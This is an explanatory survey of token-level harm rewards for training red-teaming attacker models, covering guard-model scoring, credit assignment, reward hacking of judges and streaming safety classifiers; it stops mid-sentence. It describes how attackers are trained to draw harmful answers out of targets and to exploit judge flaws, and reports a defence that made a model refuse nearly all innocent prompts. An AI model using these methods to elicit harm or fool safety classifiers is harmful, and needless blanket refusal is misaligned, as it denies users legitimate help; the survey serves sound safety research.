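# Token-level harm rewards for training attacks on language models: how they are built and where they mislead

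## What is a harm reward, and why score single tokens?

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it misbehave in order to find and fix its weaknesses. People did this by hand at first, and many still do. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 such attacks for other researchers to study. In automated red teaming, a second language model, the attacker, writes the messages. It is trained on a harm reward, a number that measures how harmful the answer to its message was. The reward usually lies between 0 and 1, and in most systems another model assigns it.

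Most systems give one harm score to a whole message. A token-level harm reward gives a score to each token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes (a word or part of one). This is appealing because a single score for a message carries little information about which words account for it. Whether the token scores still measure harm depends on how they are computed.

### The attacker, the target and the judge

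The attacker receives a goal and writes a message. The target, which is the model under test, answers. A judge, meaning any model or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, reads the answer (usually along with the message) and returns a harm score. Often the judge is a guard model, a classifier trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. The score is the attacker's reward. Training makes the attacker slightly more likely to write messages that scored well, and the loop repeats. One message and its answer make up a turn. Some attackers get only one turn, while others get several.

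Targets usually sample their answers at random, so the same message can fail once and succeed the next time. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) therefore defines the reward as an average over the target's possible answers. With $x$ for the message, $y$ for the answer and $h(x,y)$ for the judge's score:

$$R(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{target}(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,h(x,y)\,]$$

Under this definition, a message whose answers score 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half has a reward of 0.5. A training run that samples only one answer per message will record 0.9 or 0.1, so the attacker learns from a noisy estimate of the reward even when the judge makes no mistakes.

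Working loops have more parts than this. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, add a model that generates the goals, and their target is a whole financial-services application with filters around it. When the target returns nothing or the judge's output is unreadable, they score the case as full compliance, so that a crashed server is not counted as a successful attack, and then drop it from training.

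Developers train attackers to find failures before anyone else does and to produce data for safety training, which has tended to rely on fixed collections of attack prompts. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can learn to deflect a fixed collection and still fail against an attacker that changes its approach. They therefore train the attacker and the defending model in alternation. They also found that models stripped of their safety training do not automatically attack well, which is a reason to train an attacker instead of just prompting one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company trained its attacker with as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs.

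Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced the trained attacker in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They attacked a chatbot with 280 billion parameters and trained a smaller model as a classifier to recognise offensive replies. An untrained attacker, given a simple prompt, wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The team then used reinforcement learning to train attackers with a reward of $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the classifier's probability that the whole reply is offensive. This reward rises steeply as $p$ approaches 1, from about 0.7 at $p = 0.5$ to 2.3 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99.

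The most aggressive of these attackers drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word, so it was mostly repeating one trick. The same classifier was used both to reward the attacker and to measure its success, so the 40% may include replies that were wrongly classified as offensive. Perez and colleagues wrote that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, and that one with many false positives should only be used to pick out candidates for other classifiers or people to check.

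### How a score changes the attacker

Reinforcement learning treats writing a message as a series of choices. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacker-training methods, uses the standard setup. The state is the attacker's instructions plus whatever it has written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the attacker itself, which gives each possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward.

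Two further quantities matter for what follows. The value function $V(s)$ is the reward that the attacker can expect from state $s$ if it carries on writing as it currently does. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the choice of token $t$ was than that expectation. Policy-gradient methods then follow the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

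where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $x_t$ the token it chose. In words: make each token more likely if its advantage is positive, less likely if it is negative, and in proportion to the size.

For harm rewards, the common algorithms differ mainly in what they use for $A_t$. REINFORCE, the simplest, uses the final reward for every token, often after subtracting an average. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several messages for the same goal and compares each message's reward with the group's average, so every token in a message again gets the same number. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value function after each token, so each token gets its own advantage. Perez and colleagues used an older, related algorithm that also has a critic.

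PPO has a second feature that is easy to confuse with the penalty described below. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, maximising the plain objective can change the policy far too much in one update. PPO therefore computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a narrow band. This limits the size of each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

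For that, most attackers carry a penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. *Stable-GFlowNet* notes that attackers tend to collapse onto a single high-reward message without a restraint of this kind. Perez and colleagues trained attackers with penalties of several strengths. The weakest penalty produced the 40% attacker that relied heavily on one word, while the strongest produced questions about as varied and effective as those of paid human adversaries. Zheng and colleagues also found the penalty essential for effective training.

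The penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary language whether or not the judge is right. All the information about harm comes from $R$, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the parent technique, calls "at best a proxy objective". If the judge gives a high score to a harmless answer, training will push the attacker towards eliciting more answers like it.

### One score for forty tokens

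Suppose an attacker writes a 40-token message, the target answers, and the judge scores the answer 0.9. Answers to other messages for the same goal averaged 0.5. Suppose also that tokens 12 to 15 caused the higher score, and that the rest are greeting and padding.

Under the simplest form of GRPO, each of the 40 tokens receives an advantage of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so training makes the greeting more likely as well as the four tokens that worked. The credit-assignment problem is the problem of working out which earlier choices deserve a later reward.

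The shared score is noisy, but it isn't wrong on average. Padding appears in bad messages as well as good ones, so over many messages the increases and decreases in its probability roughly cancel, while useful tokens keep a net gain. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that one score per output works reasonably well for single outputs of thousands of tokens but breaks down in tasks with dozens of turns and 100,000 tokens or more. A 40-token message is much shorter than either, so length alone is a weak argument for token-level rewards.

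The case is stronger for conversations, because a message at turn one may deserve credit for a success at turn five. Bullwinkel and colleagues score the target's answer at every turn and reward each message for the answer it receives. They call this "proper credit assignment", but that seems to overstate what the method does, because an opening message that meets a refusal earns almost nothing, even if it helped a later message succeed.

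A separate problem arises when every message in a group scores zero. Every advantage is then zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. Splitting each message's score among its tokens doesn't help, because each token's share is also zero.

PPO's critic already breaks one final score down by token. Say the critic predicts a reward of 0.50 before the message begins, 0.52 after token 11, and 0.80 after token 15. In the simplest version of the calculation, each token's credit is the change in the prediction that it caused, and the last token's credit takes in the gap between the last prediction and the actual reward:

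| Tokens | Prediction before | Prediction or reward after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 11 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 12 to 15 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| 16 to 40 | 0.80 | 0.90 (actual reward) | 0.10 |

The credits add up to 0.40, the same surplus that GRPO gave to every token. Most of it goes to the right tokens here, but only because the example assumes a good critic. Zhang calls an accurate critic "notoriously difficult" to train for language models, and a poor one will produce credits that look just as precise but are less accurate.

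The other route is to change the reward itself, so that each token has its own number before the learning algorithm starts. This is tempting because, as *From r to Q* (2024) notes, the standard method treats the reward as one verdict on a whole response yet optimises token by token. The obvious choice is equal shares, which would give each of the 40 tokens 0.9/40 = 0.0225. A decaying scheme gives token $i$ of $L$ a reward of $r\gamma^{L-i}$, so with $\gamma = 0.95$ the last token gets the full 0.9 and the first gets about 0.12. *Robust Critics* (2026) objects that equal shares ignore the fact that some words matter more than others, and that decay assumes later words matter more, for which there is no obvious reason. Neither scheme depends on which words the response contains. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, take the words into account by hiding tokens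 and measuring how the score changes.

### Two meanings of "token-level harm"

"Token-level harm reward" can refer to a score for each token of the target's answer. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), for example, labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial while the target is still generating its answer. The labels show where in the text harm occurs, and a system can use them to interrupt the answer.

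The term can also refer to credit for each token of the attacker's message, rather than the target's reply, as in the 40-token example. This credit measures how much the attacker's choice of a token contributed to what the target wrote afterwards.

A token's harm score can differ completely from its credit for a harmful answer. An innocent word in the message may carry most of the credit, while an abusive word with a high harm score may have negative credit because it made the target refuse. Perez and colleagues found early evidence of this difference. In their reinforcement-learning runs, at most 19% of the attacker's questions were offensive, yet in one run over 40% of the replies were. At least half of the offensive replies in that run must therefore have followed inoffensive questions.

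Some systems add a score for how harmful the attacker's own message looks, which is also a harm score, not credit. *Red-Bandit* (2025) compared three rewards from the same guard model: one for the attacker's prompt, one for the target's response, and an equal mix. The prompt-only reward gave the best balance of performance, diversity and efficiency, with a separate classifier judging success from the target's answers. Belaire and colleagues also try to draw harm out of the target, but they *subtract* the harm of the attacker's message to make attacks harder to detect.

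Scores on the answer also can't be turned into credit for the message without a further step. If an answer becomes harmful at its 120th token, we still don't know which word of the message led to it. Zhang defines a message token's credit as the expected reward with that token minus the expected reward with an alternative in its place, keeping everything before it the same. Estimating this properly requires going back to each position in the message, trying alternatives, letting the attacker finish, and running the target and the judge again. At ten reruns per position, a 40-token message needs 400 extra answers, each with its own verdict. Methods that need less compute replace the reruns with a prediction or with a judge's score for an edited text, and Zhang treats these numbers as proxies until someone has checked them against reruns.

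Even with four hundred reruns, the token scores would still reflect the judge's mistakes. If the judge had given 0.9 to a refusal, the reruns would show which words led to the error, and training would make the attacker more likely to use them again.

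## How is a whole response given a harm score?

When a method splits a harm score among tokens, as with the 0.9 in the forty-token example, the meaning of each token's share depends on what the original score measured. In many systems, that score is the probability that a guard model gives to the word "unsafe". Other systems use how strongly a judge leans toward "yes" or "no", grades on a rubric, closeness to a reference answer, or the target model's own probabilities.

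### The probability of the word "unsafe"

Meta's Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) is an ordinary language model with extra training as a classifier. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories, an instruction to check either the user's message or the AI's answer, the conversation, and the required output format. The model then writes either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the text violates.

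Each of those two words is a single token, so a developer can use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" just before it writes its verdict, rather than the verdict itself. Meta's documentation for a later version, *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, describes the same procedure.

The calculation starts from logits, the raw numbers that a language model gives to every token it could write next. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With $z_u$ for the logit of "unsafe" and $z_s$ for the logit of "safe":

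$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

Suppose the logits are 3 for the harmful label and 1 for the safe label. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, so the harm score is 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, which ignores every token except the two labels. Some code includes the whole vocabulary in the denominator instead. If the other tokens add 2.0 to it, the score drops to 20.1/24.8, or 0.81. The two versions give nearly the same score when the guard puts nearly all its probability on the two labels.

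SISL's *Llamaguard* documents a scorer in a red-teaming toolkit that uses the probability of "unsafe" over the whole vocabulary. To score a single category, it multiplies that probability by the probability that the category's code comes next. In the documentation's examples, the claim that ibuprofen is great for any sort of illness scores 0.91 for specialised advice and 0.0002 for privacy violations. Because of the multiplication, a text that breaks two rules can get a low score for whichever category the guard would list second.

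The score is always relative to a list of rules. Inan and colleagues deliberately trained Llama Guard to depend on the list by deleting the violated categories from it in some training examples and changing the label to "safe". Llama Guard 3's default list covers specialised financial, medical and legal advice, so an attacker rewarded on the full list can earn a high score by getting the target to give tax advice. Meta also warns that judging defamation, intellectual property and election claims may require up-to-date facts, which the guard may not have. Other classifiers have different rules and weaknesses. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports reward hacking when a hate-speech classifier replaced Llama Guard.

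The score also doesn't measure severity. The people who labelled Llama Guard's 13,997 training texts recorded whether each was safe and which category it fell into, but not how bad it was. A score of 0.99 means the guard is more confident that a response is unsafe than it would be at 0.7. A crude insult that plainly breaks a rule can therefore score higher than a vague answer that would do more damage. The guard doesn't check whether the instructions in an answer would work, either.

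### Why a continuous score can behave like a binary one

In the two-label formula, the score depends only on the gap between the logits:

| Logit of "unsafe" minus logit of "safe" | Harm score |
|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 |
| −2 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.998 |
| 8 | 0.9997 |

Moving the gap from 0 to 2 adds 0.38 to the reward, while moving it from 6 to 8 adds about 0.002. Guards spend much of their time at the flat ends. Liu, Huang and colleagues plotted the confidence of four guard models on one set of test prompts, and for three of them most verdicts had a confidence between 90% and 100%. That corresponds to harm scores above 0.9 or below 0.1. (Whether a confidence of 90% means being right nine times in ten is a separate question, about calibration.)

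Such a score gives the attacker little guidance about which of two failed messages came closer to succeeding. Some training algorithms then magnify these small differences. The usual form of GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards within the group. In a group of two messages scoring 0.990 and 0.998, this gives advantages of about −1 and +1, the same as for scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The attacker then learns as much from a negligible difference in the guard's confidence as from a real success.

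### Softened verdicts

*Dialogue Action Tokens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to a judge from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The judge answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an attack succeeded. The attacker held three-round conversations, and a small planner network steered it by placing two artificial tokens, the ones the title refers to, in front of the conversation. The reward covered the whole conversation.

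A binary verdict gives every failed conversation a zero. Li and colleagues therefore compared the logits of "Yes" and "No" to get a continuous reward. If the logit for "No" is higher by 5 in one failed conversation and by 1 in another, their softmax scores are 0.007 and 0.27, and the attacker can learn from the difference.

A response that moves the judge closer to "Yes" may not be any closer to causing harm. A refusal that repeats the request's vocabulary might shift the judge's logits toward "Yes" more than a curt refusal would, while revealing no more harmful information. By the judge's yes-or-no verdicts, the trained attacker did succeed in 29% of conversations, up from 5% before training, but that result combines the effects of the planner, the training method and the reward.

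*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of "yes" to answer a narrower question, whether the answer meets the criterion written for a particular goal. One example criterion is whether the answer urges daily exercise. Such advice is harmless, but it is useful for testing prompt injection, where text hidden in a document or web page is meant to make the target do something the user never asked for. A general harm score would miss this attack even if it succeeded.

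When the goal is unsafe content, Beutel and colleagues average this probability with a score $m$ from a general moderation classifier:

$$R = 0.5\,p(\text{yes}) + 0.5\,m$$

An answer that meets the criterion ($p = 1$) but looks harmless to the classifier ($m = 0.1$) earns 0.55. One that looks unsafe ($m = 0.9$) but misses the criterion completely ($p = 0$) earns 0.45, and one that meets the criterion and looks unsafe earns 0.95. Because the formula adds the two parts, an attacker can get around half the reward by satisfying only one of them. Multiplying them would have prevented this, but more rewards would have been near zero early in training.

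### Rubrics and reference answers

With a rubric, a judge grades a response on several dimensions, and the grades are combined into one score. Li and colleagues used a rubric in another experiment, on social skills. The judge graded simulated conversations on seven dimensions, including goal completion, believability and secret keeping, and a combined grade served as the reward. The judge was GPT-4, except during training, when they used the cheaper GPT-3.5. A rubric for harm could grade how far the target complied, how specific its answer was and whether the content was correct.

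Grading a response on several criteria, such as specificity and correctness, reflects severity, which the guard's probability leaves out. But the combined grade doesn't show which criteria earned the points. If specificity counts as much as correctness, an answer full of confident, invented detail can score as high as a dangerous one, and the attacker will learn to elicit whichever is easier.

Another approach is to write a harmful reference answer in advance and reward responses for being similar to it. Typically, an embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the reward is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction. This score reflects topic well but intent poorly, so a refusal that discusses the request at length can score high, while an answer that reaches the same harmful end by a different method can score low.

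### The target's own probability of a chosen answer

Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Atoxia*, dispensed with the judge. They start from a chosen harmful answer $y^*$, and the attacker writes a question $x$ together with an opening $o$ for the target's reply. The reward is the log-probability that the target gives to the chosen answer:

$$R(x, o) = \log p_{\text{target}}(y^* \mid x, o) = \sum_i \log p_{\text{target}}(y^*_i \mid x, o, y^*_{<i})$$

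The right-hand side is the same quantity written token by token. If the answer has five tokens and the target gives each a probability of 0.5, the reward is 5 × log 0.5, or −3.5. If a better question raises each probability to 0.8, the reward rises to −1.1. The target doesn't have to generate any text during training. The reward changes with small shifts in the target's probabilities even while the target would still refuse, so the attacker avoids the groups of identical zero rewards that a strict judge produces.

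These per-token numbers measure how predictable each token of a fixed text is, not how harmful it is. "The" may contribute as much to the sum as the word that makes the answer dangerous. Long answers also score lower than short ones at the same probability per token, so rewards for different chosen answers aren't comparable.

The formula has two further flaws. An equally harmful answer that differs from $y^*$ gets no reward unless it also makes $y^*$ more likely. The attacker also has access to $y^*$, so it could raise the reward by putting parts of that answer into its own question or opening. Language models readily repeat text from their recent input, so the harmful content would then come from the attacker. The method also needs the target's probabilities, which companies often don't provide, although Du and colleagues found that attackers trained on open models could succeed against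 GPT-4o.

Their own ablation suggests that this reward usually tracks harm. They tested attackers before and after training, against four target models and on two test sets, with GPT-4o judging the answers. Success on the first attempt rose in seven of the eight comparisons, for example from 17.0% to 41.5% against Llama 3 on goals drawn from human red-teaming conversations. Against Mistral on the same goals, it fell from 42.2% to 28.6%.

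### Harm and refusal in one reward

A harm score can't distinguish a good answer from a needless refusal, because both score near zero. If the target is being trained too, it can therefore win by refusing everything. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that another defence method, LLM-LAT, reduced harmful answers almost to nothing, but also cut the share of innocent prompts that one Llama model answered on a standard test from 92.4% to 0.4%.

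In one system, a single model plays both attacker and defender. A guard model gives three yes-or-no labels: whether the attacker's message is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. The attacker is rewarded when the answer is harmful, and also when the defender answers a harmful message or refuses a harmless one. The defender receives the negative of both rewards.

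With each part worth 1 point (a simplification, since the weights are adjustable), the attacker's reward works out as follows:

| Attacker's message | Defender's answer | For harm | For refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, no refusal | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Harmful | Refusal | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmful | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Refusal | −1 | +1 | 0 |
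| Harmless | Harmless, no refusal | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Three different outcomes earn zero here: a harmful answer to an innocent question, a tactful and safe reply to a harmful request, and a needless refusal. Most people would count the first as a serious failure. Unequal weights would separate it from the other two, but those two tie whatever the weights. Further terms reward the attacker for following the output format and for keeping the intent of its starting prompt. The total is a sensible score for the game, but it doesn't measure the amount of harm, and splitting it among tokens would mix credit for harm with credit for everything else.

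Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee for a simpler version of the game. At an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least as well as a plain refusal. The guarantee is about the reward model's score, so an unsafe answer can meet it if the reward model wrongly rates that answer as safe.

### Which text should the judge score?

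Llama Guard checks messages and answers as separate tasks. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a check on the user's message must leave out the answer, while a check on the answer must include both texts, because the message provides context. Without that context, "yes, that would work" could be a reply to almost anything. But including the message means that the attacker writes part of the text that determines its reward. SISL warns that Llama Guard has sometimes flagged the user's input although the answer was harmless. An attacker could exploit this by making its own message look more harmful.

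Leaving out the user's message can also affect the score. When SISL's code receives only an answer, it inserts "Hello!" as the user's message, so the guard scores the answer as a reply to a greeting.

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, score the text both ways. With $x$ for the attacker's text, $y$ for the target's, $c$ for the conversation so far and $h$ for Llama Guard's probability of "unsafe", their reward is

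$$R = \alpha\,h(y) + \zeta\,h(x, y) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{target}}(x \mid c)}{|x|}$$

where $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are weights and $|x|$ is the length of the attacker's text. The middle term is there for exchanges in which each text is harmless alone but the two are harmful together. It can also rise because the attacker's text is harmful by itself. The last term rewards text that the target would find likely, which discourages gibberish but doesn't stop the attacker from writing fluent abuse.

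### Red-Bandit's comparison of three rewards

The remaining option is to score the attacker's message and ignore the answer. *Red-Bandit* compared three rewards, all from Llama Guard, and this one performed best. The attacker learned first from 80,000 existing attack prompts and then through reinforcement learning with one of the three rewards. At test time it had 20 attempts at each of 200 harmful goals, and a goal counted as a success if a separate classifier judged at least one answer harmful.

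| Reward on | Success against Llama-3.1-8B | Success against Qwen-8B | Similarity among attacks (lower is more varied) | Training time | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's message | 56.0% | 82.0% | 0.673 | 24 hours | 67.8 GB |
| Target's answer | 46.0% | 76.0% | 0.693 | 42 hours | 72.5 GB |
| Both | 58.5% | 77.5% | 0.684 | 40 hours | 72.5 GB |

The message-only reward saves a lot of time because training never has to run the target. The evidence on success is weaker. Out of 200 goals, the mixed reward leads by five on Llama, and the message-only reward leads the mixed reward by nine on Qwen. The table doesn't report variation between training runs. Only the twenty-goal gap between the message and answer rewards on Llama looks substantial.

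The paper also states that its training data partly overlap with the test goals. It argues that the comparison is still fair because the overlap is the same for all three rewards, but this doesn't quite follow. A reward that keeps the attacker closer to the prompts it has memorised would benefit more from the overlap, and nobody has checked whether the message-only reward does this.

Even a tie would be puzzling, because the message-only reward contains no information about the target. The easiest way to make a guard call a message unsafe is to ask outright for something harmful, which a safety-trained target should refuse. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham subtract the quantity that this reward maximises.

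The 20 attempts may be part of the explanation. If all goals were equally hard and the attempts were independent, an attacker would reach a 56% success rate if only 4% of its messages worked, and 46% if 3% did. An attacker with modestly effective but varied messages can therefore do well on such a test, and the message-only reward produced the most varied messages. The attacker may also have learned how to disguise a request from the 80,000 attack prompts before reinforcement learning began, in which case the reward only needed to keep the request harmful.

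The early fine-tuning probably does not explain the whole result. In a separate experiment with a different attacker, *Red-Bandit* found that reinforcement learning on the message-only reward raised first-attempt success against Llama-3.1-8B from 38.5% to 55.8%. That test counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, so it shows that the target refused less often, but not necessarily that it did more harm. The three-way comparison has no row for the attacker before reinforcement learning, so it cannot show how much any of the three rewards added.

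## How do classifiers score a response token by token?

Chat applications usually show an answer while the target model is still generating it. A guard model that scores only complete answers therefore flags a harmful one after the user has read it. Developers built streaming classifiers to solve this problem. These produce a new score after every token, so an application can stop a harmful answer partway through.

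A classifier's token-by-token scores look like a ready-made harm reward, but no published work appears to have trained an attacker on them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues name Qwen3Guard, which has a streaming version, among the judges for their self-play game, but they compute the reward from the whole answer at the end of each turn.

The closest case involves personal data instead of harm. One of the attackers that Liu, Kemik and colleagues describe must write a given piece of personal information in a form that a detector misses. Its reward is based on the detector's confidence on each token, but these confidences are combined into a single reward for the whole attack. The detector is also the target, so it scores the attacker's text rather than a response from another model.

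Nobody has measured how rewards from a streaming harm classifier would affect an attacker's training, but the way these classifiers are trained shows what those rewards would measure.

### Local scores and prefix scores

A token's score can answer two different questions. A local score says whether this token is harmful where it stands. A prefix score says how likely the whole answer is to prove harmful, given the prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of the answer:

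$$p_t = P(\text{whole answer is harmful} \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

Suppose a classifier gives these prefix scores after four successive tokens:

| Token | Prefix score | Increment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The increments add up to 0.93, the last score minus the first. The third token changed the forecast most, but it may be a harmless word. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that condemns poaching and then turns, with the word "However", to a guide for would-be poachers. "However" should have a local score near zero, yet a good forecast should jump when it appears. Conversely, a slur near the end of an answer whose forecast is already 0.95 has a high local score and almost no increment.

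An attacker rewarded with the raw prefix score at every token would gain another 9.5 if the answer above ran on for ten more tokens at 0.95, even if those tokens added no harm. Increments avoid this problem, so they are a safer form of frequent reward, but they still score the target's words rather than the attacker's.

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train a prefix score directly as a forecast. For each prefix they sample continuations, have a guard model judge every completed answer, and average the verdicts:

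$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h\big(x,\; y_{\le t} + \text{continuation}_m\big)$$

Here $h$ is the guard's score and $M$ is the number of completed answers per prefix, which is 16 in the main setup. If 12 of the 16 answers completed from a prefix score 1 and the other four score 0, the classifier learns to output their average, 0.75, for that prefix.

This forecast is the value function from reinforcement learning with a harm score as the reward, except that the continuations came from four Llama and Qwen models. If another target tends to stop and refuse where those four would continue, the forecast will be too high for that target, and an attacker trained on it would be rewarded for openings that don't lead to harmful responses.

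Kavumba and colleagues contrast their method with boundary detection, where the classifier looks for the first prefix that is already unsafe. An answer that promises to explain how to build a bomb, but breaks off before the first step, would be safe so far but still get a high forecast of harm. In practice, the two approaches are closer than this contrast suggests. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports that Qwen3Guard's streaming version also gets its boundary labels by sampling continuations. The boundary is set at the earliest prefix whose continuations are mostly unsafe, and a language model then confirms the choice.

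The available tests don't say much about which approach finds the right place. Kavumba and colleagues used 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the sentence where the harm begins. Their largest classifier raised the alarm by the end of that sentence in 92.6% of cases, against 89.9% for the comparable Qwen3Guard model. But in 91% of the answers, the marked sentence was the first one. A classifier that flagged every answer at its first token would have scored 100%. (It would have failed their separate test on harmless answers, where their classifier raised false alarms 4.5% of the time.)

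### Learning from a label for the whole answer

Most safety datasets say only whether a complete answer is harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trained a streaming classifier on labels of this kind. They gave a language model an extra output that predicts, after each token, the label of the full answer. With $H$ for that label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the main part of the loss is

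$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}(H,\, p_t)$$

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Every prefix of a harmful answer is labeled 1, even if it contains only the word "The".

The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses two conversations to explain what goes wrong. They share a harmless opening, after which only one turns harmful. On the shared opening, the loss is $-\log p - \log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. The paper treats this as a mistake because the opening is harmless.

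The score of 0.5 is correct as a forecast, since half of the training texts with that opening turned harmful, but it is badly wrong as a local score. It also reflects the training set rather than the world. If nine in ten of the training texts with that opening had turned harmful, the same words would have scored 0.9.

As training progressed, Sharma and colleagues also gradually replaced each prediction with the highest one so far in the response, so that raw scores of 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 become 0.10, 0.70 and 0.70. This suits a filter, because an application can't take back the decision to stop an answer, so the score never needs to fall. Used as a reward, though, a running maximum would give permanent credit for a single false alarm.

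Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss. Their cheapest classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations of the model it protects. They average its logits over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$, and weight the loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour high logits. Take three positions with logits of −4, −4 and 3, and $\tau = 1$. The third gets 99.8% of the weight. A harmful conversation then trains the probe almost entirely at the point where it is already suspicious, and the harmless opening can keep its low score. In a harmless conversation, the same weights concentrate the penalty on the most suspicious position, which is where a false alarm would occur. Averaging and weighting each reduced the success of attacks on a fixed collection of jailbreaks, and the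 two together reduced it most.

The resulting number is partly a local score and partly a forecast. It rises when harmful content appears, but it is an average over 16 tokens, so it is impossible to tell from the number alone which of them caused the rise.

A prefix classifier can also do well without reading the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report from the company Astroware, describes an extreme case in the company's own product. Each unsafe answer in the training data had a marked onset, the first character of the passage that made it unsafe. Tokens before the onset were labeled safe and all later ones unsafe. In the first training set, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers were harmful from their first token, so the classifier could usually guess the label from the prompt.

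Lenin and colleagues tested for this with pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. The classifier handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained it on 106,043 more answers and averaged the old and new models. About half of the unsafe answers in the added data turn harmful partway through. The average F1 score, which combines precision with the share of harmful cases caught, rose from 72.8 to 83.6 across six benchmarks.

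A reward from the first version would have had a value at every token, but it would have jumped at the first token of the answer and stayed there. The attacker would therefore have been rewarded for sending a harmful request no matter how the target replied.

### FineHarm and the parts of speech

Li, Sheng and colleagues tried to label individual tokens. Their dataset, FineHarm (June 2025), contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers, of which 12,837 have harmful answers. Some answers came from an existing safety dataset, and an uncensored Llama model wrote others. Three moderation systems voted on whether each of these new answers was harmful.

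Only 160 of the harmful answers followed a harmless prompt, but the dataset also has 6,091 harmless answers to harmful prompts. The shortcut that ruined the first HaloGuard classifier, flagging every answer to a harmful prompt, would fail here because about a third of those answers are harmless.

The team tried three ways of marking the harmful tokens.

The first method compares a safety-trained version of a language model with an uncensored one. Each version assigns a probability to every token in the harmful answer, and a token counts as harmful if the two probabilities differ by a large amount, here 0.5. As an invented example, suppose the answer begins with "Sure", and the uncensored model gives that word a probability of 0.90 while the safety-trained model, which would probably refuse, gives it 0.02. The difference of 0.88 marks "Sure" as harmful. Later in the answer, the two models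 may give a dangerous ingredient similar probabilities, say 0.80 and 0.70, and the method would leave it unmarked. The method therefore detects where a safety-trained model would have written something else. That is often where it would have refused, and the harm may come much later.

In the second method, GPT-4o-mini deletes as few words as it can to make the answer harmless, and the deleted words count as harmful. This at least tests what the words do in the text, though it relies on another model's assessment of whether the remaining text is harmless.

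The researchers inspected the results of both methods and found neither reliable, so they kept a third method, which uses grammar. A language model labels each sentence as harmful or harmless, and the researchers discard answers whose sentence labels contradict the label for the whole answer. They then mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful and leave function words, such as prepositions, unmarked. In the harmful answers to harmful prompts, 32.8% of the words are marked, and these words come from 46.0% of the sentences.

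They trained a streaming content monitor on these labels, with a loss in three parts:

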